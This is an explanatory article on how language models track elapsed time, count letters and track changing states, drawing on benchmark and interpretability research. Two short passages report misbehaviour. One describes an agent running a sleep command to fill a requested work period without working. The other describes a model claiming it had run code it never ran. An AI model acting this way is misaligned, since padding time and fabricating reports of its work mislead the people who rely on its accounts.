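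The right choice depends on how long the user was away and how quickly the information changes. The list of United Nations members rarely changes, so an agent that fetched it three days ago can safely reuse it, but a live auction price may be wrong after three minutes. The researchers created 76 scenarios of this kind, sorted them into three levels of time sensitivity, and gave each level its own typical time gaps.

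| Time sensitivity | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | List of UN members | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium | Weather forecast | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| High | Price in a live auction | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

GPT-4o wrote the conversations from handwritten examples, and the researchers then filtered the conversations. They kept hints such as "still" or "try again now" out of the user's last question because these would have revealed the time gap.

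Students and paid crowd workers read the conversations with the time gaps shown and chose whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool. If they were unsure, they could mark which way they leaned. At least five people judged each sample. The researchers discarded surveys from people who repeatedly wanted fresh data after a short gap but not after a longer one. They then gave the conversations to 18 models and measured how often each model made the choice people preferred, using a normalised score on which random guessing gives about 50%.

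### Timestamps helped only a little

Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. As in the mile run, the model's context was the same for all three gaps.

Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65%. OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, but most of the others hardly changed.

To test whether the models had trouble subtracting the timestamps, which were in a standard computer format such as 2025-12-04T10:22:44Z, Cheng and colleagues wrote the elapsed time next to the timestamp, for example "2 minutes passed". Most models did no better than with timestamps alone, and the few that improved gained at most one to four percentage points. So subtraction was not the obstacle for most models, since stating how long the user had been away still had little influence on whether they called the tool.

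Timestamps made most models call tools more often whether the gap was short or long, including when people thought a new call was unnecessary. A model that used the gap should have called the tool more often after long gaps and less often after short ones. The models also called tools more often in conversations with more turns, even when the researchers compared only conversations with gaps of around three minutes, or only those with gaps of around three days. The models may have treated the number of turns as a sign of how much time had passed, much as they might use token time.

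The researchers also read the chains of thought of six Qwen3 models. These included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases, and a more general word about time, such as "hour" or "date", in at most 16%, so it is unsurprising that switching on the chain of thought helped little or not at all. In 25% of samples, Qwen3-1.7B also called the tool after its chain of thought had concluded that it should answer directly. For Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more, this happened in at most 2% of samples, so it explains few of their errors.

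### Reminders, examples and further training

Instructions that told the model its environment might change and to "be aware of the time elapsed" had almost no effect. The researchers then wrote longer instructions with worked examples. In one, an agent that has found a houseplant's soil wet has no reason to check it again five minutes later, but does after four days. These instructions helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini substantially and most other models very little.

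Further training worked much better. The researchers used a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that gives a model two responses to the same input and raises the probability of the one people preferred relative to the other. They trained five open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, and gave more weight to clear cases. If *S* is the average human judgment, from 0 for "answer directly" to 3 for "call the tool", the training required a margin between the two responses of

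*δ = |S − 1.5|*

The margin was 1.5 when everybody wanted a new tool call (*S* = 3), but only 0.1 when opinion was almost evenly split (*S* = 1.6).

All five models agreed with people far more often after this training. The researchers trained them on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26, so memorising the right choice for each scenario cannot explain the improvement. Even small models can evidently learn to take the gap into account, so the original failure is unlikely to have come from a lack of capacity. More probably, their earlier training had done little to encourage the use of timestamps.

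### Whether freshness is a matter of taste

This experiment arguably measures agreement with other people's preferences rather than timekeeping. One person may want a restaurant's waiting time checked again after three minutes, while another would find that excessive. The survey's instructions also influenced the answers by suggesting that stock prices may need fetching again within seconds or minutes and the list of UN members perhaps once a year. A model could track elapsed time exactly and still differ from the respondents on when information needs fetching again.

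This is a good reason not to read a score of 65% as "wrong 35% of the time". But a different standard doesn't explain the whole pattern. An agent that is stricter than most people about freshness should still become more likely to call the tool as the time gap grows. It shouldn't treat a three-minute-old price as older because the conversation contained more messages. If the models had been applying their own standard, they should also have mentioned time more often in their chains of thought.

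The objection is weaker for tests where the correct answer doesn't depend on preference, such as tests of whether an appointment is in the past.

### Advice about an appointment that has passed

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who books a medical check-up for 6 May. The assistant's notes include fasting beforehand, bringing her documents and resting early. On 5 June she returns to the same conversation and asks how to plan her evening. An assistant that tells her to fast for the next morning is wrong, because the check-up date passed a month ago.

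The researchers built similar conversations around visa interviews, thesis defences and other appointments. They changed only the date and how the model could learn it, keeping the conversation and the user's question the same. In one version the model had to call a clock tool. In others the user's message gave the date, or the context already contained a completed clock call. A further version stated whether the appointment date had passed. The main experiment collected 940 responses from five models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

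The models reliably called the clock when they needed it, but many still told the user to prepare for an appointment that had passed weeks or months earlier. In some of these cases, the models noted in their chain of thought that the date had passed, then ignored this in their final answer. Giving the models the date directly made the error less common, and telling them that the appointment had passed eliminated it.

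This last result seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that stating the elapsed time barely helped, but the two experiments worded the information differently. Given "Three days passed", the model still has to infer whether three days is too long for a particular kind of information. "The appointment date has passed" already includes that conclusion, so the model only has to act on it. The experiments also used different models, so the wording may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

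Su and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is working out from the dates that the appointment is over. The chains of thought they report cast some doubt on this, because a model that writes that the date has passed has already worked it out. The explicit statement may have helped partly by making the fact harder to overlook.

Models that did stop giving outdated advice often made another mistake, which was to assume that the user had attended. A clock shows only that 6 May is over. She may have missed the check-up or moved it, and since the conversation has no record of this, the assistant should ask. (The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and another language model judged the answers, so the results may not carry over exactly to real users.)

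### Negotiating against a deadline

A deadline requires an agent to keep using the time throughout a conversation. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, two agents running the same model negotiate a job offer, one as the employer and the other as the candidate. They must agree on seven topics, including salary, location and holiday, and each has a secret table of how many points each outcome is worth. They have 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The time spent generating messages counts towards this limit, and the software adds a delay as if each message were spoken at 150 words per minute.

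With OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest, agents told only the total time limit at the start reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. When they also saw the number of seconds left at the start of every turn, they reached a deal in 32%. The countdown helped more when the limit was longer, raising the rate from 0 to 8% with a 240-second limit and from 11 to 56% with a 360-second limit. When the limit was on the number of turns instead of time, the agents reached a deal in 98 to 100% of negotiations.

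The countdown hardly changed the quality of the offers, but it made agents more willing to accept them. With or without it, the last offer was worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together, more than twice the combined 9,000 points of their fallback options. The odds that an agent accepted an offer were more than six times higher with the countdown, after controlling for the offer's value and the time limit. So agents without a countdown often seem to have had a good deal available and kept haggling until time ran out.

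The model's success with turn limits shows that it could negotiate. It doesn't prove that timekeeping was the whole problem, because a turn limit not only removes the need to estimate elapsed time but also means that a long message uses no more of the limit than a short one. The comparison between the total limit and the countdown is closer, since the rules stay the same. But a countdown both gives the time left and reminds the agent of the deadline at every turn.

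To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the countdown with the words "Deadline approaching" and an instruction to act urgently. This reminder appeared from the first reply onwards, however much time was left, and produced more deals than the countdown did. The agents could therefore settle sooner without knowing exactly how many seconds remained, just as a plea to hurry was enough to shorten replies in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

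Two further experiments tried other instructions. In one, the software repeated the total time limit at every turn. In the other, the agents had to work out the remaining time themselves before each message. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, with each figure based on 300 negotiations.

| Model | Added instruction | Limit stated once | With added instruction | Countdown |
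|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Limit repeated | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Limit repeated | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Limit repeated | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Work out time left | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Work out time left | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Work out time left | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

Repeating the limit did much less than the countdown, so the countdown was more than a reminder that a limit existed.

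The results for working out the time are more revealing, because the agents could have done this all along. Their instructions gave the speaking speed, and the whole conversation was in their context. At 150 words per minute, or 2.5 words per second, the calculation is

*time left = total limit − words so far / 2.5*

After 300 words, 120 seconds have passed, which leaves 180 of the original 300 seconds. The true remainder is somewhat lower because generating the messages also takes time. These agents had enough information for a reasonable estimate, whereas ChatGPT may have had no way to tell how long Husk was gone. GPT-5.1-chat-latest made good use of that information only when told to do the calculation, and then it reached more deals than with the countdown.

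The same instruction helped GPT-4.1 less than the countdown did, and it didn't help GPT-5-mini at all. In another run without the simulated speech, GPT-5-mini reached a deal within 240 seconds in 98% of negotiations when it knew only the limit, and in 21% when it also had to track the time. The researchers don't know why the effect varies so much.

They also tried the countdown on a wider range of models. It raised the rate of deals in most of the ten configurations, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. Some of the others are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached almost no deals with or without the countdown, so its problem may have been bargaining rather than keeping time. GPT-5 generated about 1,800 tokens of hidden reasoning before each message and managed only two or three messages per negotiation, so it had little chance to carry out any strategy. The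 researchers did not test people, who might also run over if they heard the limit once and had no watch.

### Working for a requested length of time

The models in the negotiations date from 2025. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer models by adding an instruction to work on a task for a full five minutes, two hours or some other period. The agents could check a clock at any time, and the instruction made clear that time mattered.

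GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the researchers asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as it needed to finish the task. It typically ran over on the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest. It came closer to the requested time on open-ended work, where there was always something left to improve.

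The software around the model made some difference. In a smaller set of runs, Astra was on time in 61% of cases in OpenAI's Codex and 27% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Fable was on time in 5% or fewer in both, so the gap between Astra and Fable comes mostly from the models. Access to a clock was not enough for Fable, but Astra's results show that a current model can follow a time instruction fairly closely.

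Even Astra did not always spend all its time on the task. The researchers reviewed 158 of its runs and found 14 in which it appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. Such a run can end on time, but the instruction had asked Astra to spend the full period completing the task as well as it could.

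## Counting the letters in a word

When Husk asked OpenAI's new voice model, GPT-Live-1, how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen", it answered "two". The correct answer is four. Gizmodo reports that it also gave another user the wrong number of Rs in "strawberry".

In the mile run, the elapsed time may have been missing from everything the model received, in which case no network could have got the answer right without new input. But the spelling of "seventeen" is fixed and will have appeared many times in the model's training data, so a better network could count the letters correctly without a clock, a tool or any other new input.

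Counting letters is still harder than it looks. Words reach the network in a form that doesn't show their individual letters, and the network combines information from different positions by averaging it, which makes totals awkward to compute.

### Words arrive as numbers

A text model receives each token as a number that identifies it in the vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary splits "strawberry" into three tokens with these numbers:

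| Token | Number the network receives | Rs in the token |
|---|---|---|
| str | 310 | 1 |
| aw | 87 | 0 |
| berry | 4,052 | 2 |

The number 4,052 doesn't show that there are two Rs, just as a catalogue number doesn't show how to spell the product's name. To count the Rs, the model must have learned how many each token contains, and it must then add 1, 0 and 2.

Another model may have to remember something different, because vocabularies vary a good deal between models. Most developers use an algorithm called byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary from frequent chunks of text (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that Claude's vocabulary splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's split it into five.

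Speech also hides a word's spelling. The double E in "seventeen" makes a single sound, as does the double R in "strawberry", so someone counting by ear would find too few of each letter. GPT-Live-1 accepts audio as well as text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, and when a user speaks to it, it has to recall the spelling from training. It can also hand a question to a stronger model in the background, but we don't know whether it did so for Husk. "Seven" and "teen" each contain two Es, so GPT-Live-1's answer would fit a guess as well as it would fit a count of only half the word.

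Models learn a good deal about the letters inside their tokens. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal numbers, on 16 open models. They put words into a sentence that asked nothing about letters, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' The probes identified a word's first, last and most frequent letter better than predictors given only its length and which letters it contained. About 70% of this advantage was present before the first layer, in the list of numbers that represents each token. When the prompt asked about the letter, the later layers added a signal that was stronger in larger models.

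But that knowledge has gaps, which seem to matter more when a token contains many letters. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked open models to count the characters in a word. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was 97.7% for single-token English words and 46.2% for those with six or more tokens. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because words with more tokens also tend to be longer, and the 97.7% figure comes from only 44 words.

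Their comparison with random strings is more convincing. For every English word, the researchers generated a string of random letters of the same length. Random strings break into smaller tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English, so each token hides fewer letters. If familiarity explained the results, the English words should have been easier. Across all the tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random inputs were easier in 23 of those 25. One of the models, Gemma4-31B, counted 11 characters in "undeclared", which has ten. Its vocabulary splits the word into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

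### Why an average is not a count

Attention is the operation by which a layer gathers information from other positions. It gives each position a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the result is the weighted average of what those positions hold. Suppose the input spells a word out with one letter per token, and an earlier layer has marked every R with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. If *k* of the *n* letters are Rs and attention weights all the letters equally, the result is

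*(k × 1 + (n − k) × 0) / n = k/n*

For "strawberry" this is 3/10, or 0.3. Writing the word twice gives 6/20, which is also 0.3, although the number of Rs has doubled. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, use this doubling argument to show that a network without any information about position could calculate proportions but not counts. To recover *k*, the network must also know *n* and multiply by it. Real models do receive information about position, so they can get *n*, but they still need the average to be precise. Two neighbouring counts differ by

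*(k + 1)/n − k/n = 1/n*

The result rounds to the right count only if the error is less than half of that. A ten-letter word allows an error of up to 0.05, while a list of 1,000 items allows only 0.0005.

The network could instead give weight only to the Rs. If there are *k* Rs, each gets a weight of 1/*k*, and a later step has to turn 1/*k* back into *k*. This works well for small counts, since 1/2 and 1/3 are far apart, but 1/50 and 1/51 differ by just 0.0004. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the network doing this conversion must grow in proportion to the length of the input. They also consider keeping a separate total for every token in the vocabulary, which requires internal lists of numbers at least as long as the vocabulary. In shorter lists, the totals interfere with one another.

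These limits apply to a network of fixed size and don't prove that transformers, the type of network behind these chatbots, can't count. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that transformers can in principle express much more complicated rules about counts, such as whether the square of one count exceeds another. But a network that can express a rule may still fail to learn it. When Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 50 items, the networks' errors rose sharply on longer sequences. Among existing models that had to answer immediately, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B got much worse as the sequences grew. Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini, whose training had included more code, mathematics or logic, did far better but also declined.

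The argument from averages is weak for "seventeen". The word has nine letters, so the averages for neighbouring counts differ by 1/9, a wide gap for a modern network. Limited precision probably explains failures on long lists much better than failures on single words.

### Counting characters to break a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, counts characters fairly well when predicting where a line of text should end. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the model does this. They gave it ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, without telling it the width. By the third line, it predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

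In one of their examples, the line width is 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space before it and a full stop after it, the word takes up ten characters. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. To get this right, it needs the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of a word it hasn't written yet. None of these numbers appears in its input.

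The model starts its count from the list of numbers that represents each token, which includes information about the token's length. Several attention heads in the first layer, each computing its own weighted average over tokens, use the previous line break as a reference point. Just after the break, a head puts all its weight on it. Later in the line, the head spreads its weight over recent tokens, until the break gets none. The head's output indicates roughly how many tokens have passed since the break, at about four characters each, with a correction if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. A head that began shifting its weight after 5 tokens and gave the break no weight after 15 would contribute about 20 characters early in the line and about 60 late in it. Because the heads shift at different distances from the break, their sum is more accurate than any single head's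 output, and heads in the next layer refine it further.

This largely avoids the trouble with averages, because the weight on the line break itself depends on how many tokens have followed it.

The network stores the count as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions, rather than as one number that grows with the count. If 150 counts had to fit on a straight line, either the largest would need enormous values or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. A curve has more room, and the network can also rotate it. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up, with a slight offset, with the curve for the line width. This makes the heads respond most strongly near the end of the line. The model needs several of these heads because one alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining,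 while others with different offsets separate the two. Later layers compare the space left with the length of the next word.

To check this account, the researchers replaced the network's internal count with the count for a different position in the line, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. They also created a kind of optical illusion using the characters "@@", which mark a place where a line count may begin in records of changes to code. Inserting these characters into the "aluminum" example drew the heads' attention away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

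So a model can count characters that it never receives, in a single forward pass, which rules out the common claim that tokens make character counting impossible. But the same model may still be unable to count the Es in "seventeen". Probes trained on its early layers were typically off by 5 characters, which is tolerable when wrapping a long line but useless for a count between one and four. The mechanism also adds up the lengths of whole tokens, while counting Es requires knowing which letters each token contains.

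Training probably matters most. Every line break in a fixed-width document shows the model whether its count was right, while very few documents state how many Es a word has. A follow-up paper, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model breaks lines, which fits this explanation.

### Correct counts behind wrong answers

Some researchers think the models count correctly and then lose the result. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave open models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the next token as the answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. The models did little better than that. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", whatever the word. Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three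 numbers.

Yet probes could read the correct count from the word's last token more than 80% of the time, even when the model answered wrongly. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues also estimated which answer was most likely at each layer, and found that the last layers lowered the probability of the correct count and raised that of the model's usual guess. Larger models, up to 9 billion parameters, and models trained further as assistants showed the same pattern.

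It is less clear how much the models had counted. A probe may pick up something that correlates with the count, such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more Es. Datta and colleagues used different words for training and testing, which prevents memorisation but not this shortcut. Acharya and colleagues built counting tasks in which length and similar clues carried no information. The number of different letters in a word was then only weakly readable from its tokens, and asking the model for that number made almost no difference. The late layers may well override a correct count in some cases, but the 80% figure probably overstates how often they have a correct count to override.

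Hidden letters can't explain errors in counting listed words or repeated tokens, because each item is visible to the model as one or more whole tokens. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), seven chat models often miscounted the words in a bracketed list. When they did, probes still recovered the true count with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.96, compared with about 0.07 for a control. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a similar fault as a "routing failure", meaning that the count exists but does not reach the answer.

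### Spelling the word out first

A model that writes the letters one at a time deals with most of these problems together. Each letter usually becomes its own token, so later passes can read the spelling from the context. The model can also write a running total next to each R:

*s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y*

At each step the model has to recognise one letter and, at most, add one to the previous figure. The last figure is the answer, so the model doesn't need to average over the whole word. Counting this way takes one update per item, and *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) explains that a chain of thought can supply those updates however long the input is.

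The method fails if the spelling is wrong or the model stops keeping a running total. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) reproduces a chain of thought in which a model first states that "strawberry" has eight letters. It then spells the word as s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r and gets nine. Next it spells the word correctly but doesn't number the letters, and again gets nine. It reaches ten only when it numbers every letter, and even then it writes that it may have the wrong word, because it "thought it was an 8-letter word". The guess from a single pass stayed in the context and interfered with the count.

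Long inputs give the model more chances to make mistakes. When Yehudai and colleagues let Gemma 2 reason step by step, it still did much worse on longer sequences. It inserted items that weren't in the sequence, lost its place, or claimed to have run code that it hadn't. That claim is a fabrication, like the mile time ChatGPT gave Husk.

Most people don't want to hear a voice assistant spell out a word before answering, so the assistant would have to spell it silently or pass the question to a model that can.

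### How well models count in 2026

Current models count short inputs well, but their scores fall as the inputs grow. In *The Position Curse* (2026), models counted lists of up to 20 items. Qwen3.5 was right 78% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion. On SyntaxBench, where models count the characters in a string, Qwen3.5 scored 69.8% with 2 billion parameters, 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion, after seeing four worked examples.

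Reasoning helps on average, but not in every case. In SyntaxBench's test without examples, a chain of thought raised accuracy on words of six or more tokens from 46.2% to 75%. The benchmark also tests whether models can tell if a word reads the same backwards. On this task, Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning when it had no examples (95.5% against 91.9%), but worse when it had four (88.6% against 95.2%). *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how far models can count. Switching on reasoning raised this limit by 64% in one model and 113% in another, and left it unchanged in two. The limit fell by 40% in another model, which kept recounting in groups until it ran out of tokens.

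In the hardest SyntaxBench task, a model must return the text between two given character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time. The benchmark covers only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may do considerably better.

Counting objects in a photograph also requires recognising them. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), models counted between 8 and 80 objects per picture, and the share of exactly correct answers ranged from 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 52% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. With more than 60 objects, even the strongest models were right only about a fifth of the time.

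### A learned answer or a general ability

Most chatbots now answer the "strawberry" question correctly. Gizmodo questions whether they really count the Rs or have been trained to give the right number to spare their makers embarrassment. Either is possible. The question has been famous since 2024 and the answer appears all over the internet, so a model could also learn to say "three" without anyone at the company intending it.

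Small changes to the question can show whether a model is counting the letters or has only learned the answer. A model that has only learned the answer will keep giving it, much as a chatbot that only estimates a typical mile time won't change its estimate when the run is shorter.

| Question | Correct answer | Learned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rs in "strawberry" | 3 | 3 |
| Rs in "strawbery" | 2 | 3 |
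| Rs in "strawberrry" | 4 | 3 |
| Es in "strawberry" | 1 | 3 |
| Rs in "strarrtrabbbery" | 5 | 3 |

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports tests of changes like these on leading chatbots in November 2025. The chatbots answered the original question correctly, but Gemini made a mistake when the question included an extra R and a distracting parenthesis, and made-up words also caused errors. These examples come from a few deliberate attempts to make the models fail, so they show that the chatbots could miscount but not how often, and newer models have since replaced them. In an example from *FOR-Prompting* (2025), another model correctly counts the Rs in the made-up word "strarrtrabbbery" by listing their positions as 3, 5, 6, 8 and 14.

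A proper test would use many words that the model can't have seen in such a question, such as made-up words or random strings like those in SyntaxBench. It would also ask about different letters, and the correct answers would be evenly spread so that a model that always answers "1" doesn't look competent just because most letters in the words occur once.

*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) kept a list-counting task the same and changed only the kind of thing in the list. The models' accuracy depended on the category, whereas someone who can count does so equally well with cities and fruit. The models' skill was therefore less general than a good score on any one category would suggest.

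GPT-Live-1 could have passed the "strawberry" test without a general ability to count letters, because memorising the well-known answer, "three", would have been enough. On at least one occasion, it still failed to give that answer.

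## Tracking a changing state over many steps

Some tasks have to follow a fixed order, because each event changes the situation that the next one acts on. Examples include tracking a computer program's variables as they change and following a ball hidden under one of several moving cups. By contrast, someone counting the Es in "seventeen" can start at either end of the word and still get four.

### Five cups and six swaps

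Five cups, A to E, stand in a row at positions 1 to 5. A ball is under cup B, at position 2. Someone then makes six swaps, each between two cups.

| Step | Positions swapped | Order of the cups | Position of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E | 2 |
| 1 | 2 and 5 | A E C D B | 5 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | C E A D B | 5 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | C E A B D | 4 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | E C A B D | 4 |
| 5 | 1 and 4 | B C A E D | 1 |
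| 6 | 3 and 5 | B C D E A | 1 |

The order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts at position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, moves it to position 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 2.

Half of the six swaps leave the ball where it is, but a player can't tell which ones without knowing where the ball is at the time. If he misses step 3, he believes the ball is still at position 5. Step 6 doesn't actually move the ball, but he records it as moving to position 3.

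He also can't recover from a mistake by tracking every later swap correctly. A swap never moves two different positions to the same one, so a wrong record stays wrong unless a second mistake cancels the first. By contrast, when a program resets a variable to 4, any earlier error in tracking that variable no longer matters.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

A model that answers immediately has to find the ball in a single forward pass. It can do this with fewer layers than swaps, because two swaps in a row amount to one larger rearrangement. With eight swaps, a first layer could combine them into four rearrangements, a second into two and a third into one. This method takes about log₂ *n* layers for *n* swaps, which is 7 layers for 100 swaps and 10 for 1,000. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list of swaps needs more layers than the model has.

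To find out whether a better method could work in a fixed number of rounds, computer scientists compare neural networks with circuits made of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between its input and its output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same for inputs of any length. These circuits may use more gates for longer inputs, and their gates can check whether at least a certain number of incoming signals are on. In the class NC1, each gate takes at most two signals, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe NC1 contains problems that TC0 doesn't, but nobody has proved it.

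A transformer resembles the first kind of circuit, since a longer input adds positions but no layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC0. Those proofs assume that the network stores each number in a limited number of bits, which grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

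*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) starts from a 1986 result that tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is "complete" for NC1, meaning that any problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a five-cup problem. If TC0 contained the five-cup problem, it would therefore contain all of NC1, and the two classes would be the same. So if the two classes differ, no transformer can track five cups through lists of every length in a single pass.

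Three cups are easier to track because, as Li and colleagues explain, their final order depends on only two running quantities, one that alternates between odd and even and one that counts in threes. A circuit of constant depth can compute both. Five is the smallest number of objects whose order can't be broken down in this kind of way.

The theorem concerns lists of every length, so it doesn't rule out that a particular model can handle six swaps, or sixty. It also doesn't give the length at which a given model will fail.

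### Adding up ticks is an easier problem

This theorem doesn't explain the mile run, even though keeping time sounds like state tracking. A stopwatch only has to add up ticks, and their order doesn't affect the total. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) notes that adding a list of numbers lies within TC0. If ChatGPT had received one tick per second while Husk was away, the theorem would not have stopped it from counting them. It more likely failed because it received no ticks.

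### Writing each state down

A chain of thought gets around the limit the same way it helps a model keep a football score. For the six swaps above, a model can write the ball's position after each swap (5, 5, 4, 4, 1, 1). The number of sequential steps in the calculation can then grow with the length of the chain of thought.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine if the number of steps it writes grows in proportion to the length of the input. A finite-state machine is any system with a fixed set of possible states and a fixed rule for moving between them, such as five cups being swapped, which have 120 possible orders. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which would be around ten steps for 1,000 swaps, the gain is slight, and they found no specific problem for which it would help.

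The proof uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its internal numbers. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The method is also slow, because tracking 1,000 swaps takes at least 1,000 tokens, or 20 seconds at 0.02 seconds per token, before the model can answer.

### How small transformers track rearrangements

Li and colleagues studied what transformers learn when they can't use a chain of thought. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, some with three objects and some with five, and trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement.

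A model could work through the list from left to right, passing the result forward one position per layer. To test this, the researchers ran a trained model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They copied internal numbers from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. If the model worked from left to right, the stretch of positions they needed to copy would grow by one with each layer.

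It roughly doubled instead, as it would in a model that combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then fours, then eights. Similarly, probes found the correct order for exponentially longer sequences in later layers. None of the models seemed to simulate the rearrangements one at a time.

Some of the models also used a shortcut. Every swap changes the arrangement from "even" to "odd" or back, so counting swaps rules out half of the possible orders. After the six swaps in the example, the arrangement must be even, which leaves 60 of the 120 orders. These models computed in their early layers whether the arrangement was odd or even, then combined rearrangements to find the exact order.

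The shortcut made the models less reliable on long sequences. Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length they had trained on, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The models without the shortcut generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Which method a model learned could depend even on the order of its training examples. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models tended to use the shortcut when they started from random weights, and to avoid it when they had already trained on ordinary text.

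The evidence fits these two methods but does not prove that the models follow them exactly. The models were also small and trained specifically on this puzzle. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow a story or a program.

### Networks that carry a state forward

A recurrent network seems better suited to this task because it reads its input in order and updates a stored state at every token. State-space models such as Mamba have a recurrent design, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) found that Mamba-style models also struggle to track states. The paper proved that Mamba and several related models fall within TC0, just like transformers.

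Having a stored state isn't enough if the network's update rule can't carry out a swap. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, shows what is missing. Leaving aside some details, it updates its state at each token by multiplying it by

*I − β k kᵀ*

where *I* is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, *k* is a list of numbers with length 1, and *β* sets the strength of the update. Suppose the state holds the contents of two cups, and *k* is (1, −1)/√2. With *β* = 2, the matrix becomes

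| | First cup before | Second cup before |
|---|---|---|
| First cup after | 0 | 1 |
| Second cup after | 1 | 0 |

which is a swap. With *β* = 1, all four entries are ½, so both cups end up with the average of the two contents and the network can no longer tell which was which. Some versions of Gated DeltaNet limit *β* to values between 0 and 1, while others allow values up to 2. In theory, the extended version can track any finite-state system, including the five cups, without writing anything down.

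*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests how far this holds in practice. Its benchmark, StateBench, has four kinds of task, which differ in how the values change:

| Kind of task | Example | What settles the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | x is 4 and never changes | Its first value |
| Reset | x becomes 4 | The last reset |
| Increment | x becomes x + 5, starting again from zero past a maximum | Every increment since the last reset |
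| Swap | x and y exchange values | The history of x and of every variable it has exchanged values with |

In the first two kinds, changing a value partway through rarely affects the final answer. In a typical task of these kinds, a change could affect the answer at only 8% of the steps, compared with about 75% in the increment and swap tasks. A collection of short Python functions included many at both extremes, so ordinary code involves the harder kind of tracking too.

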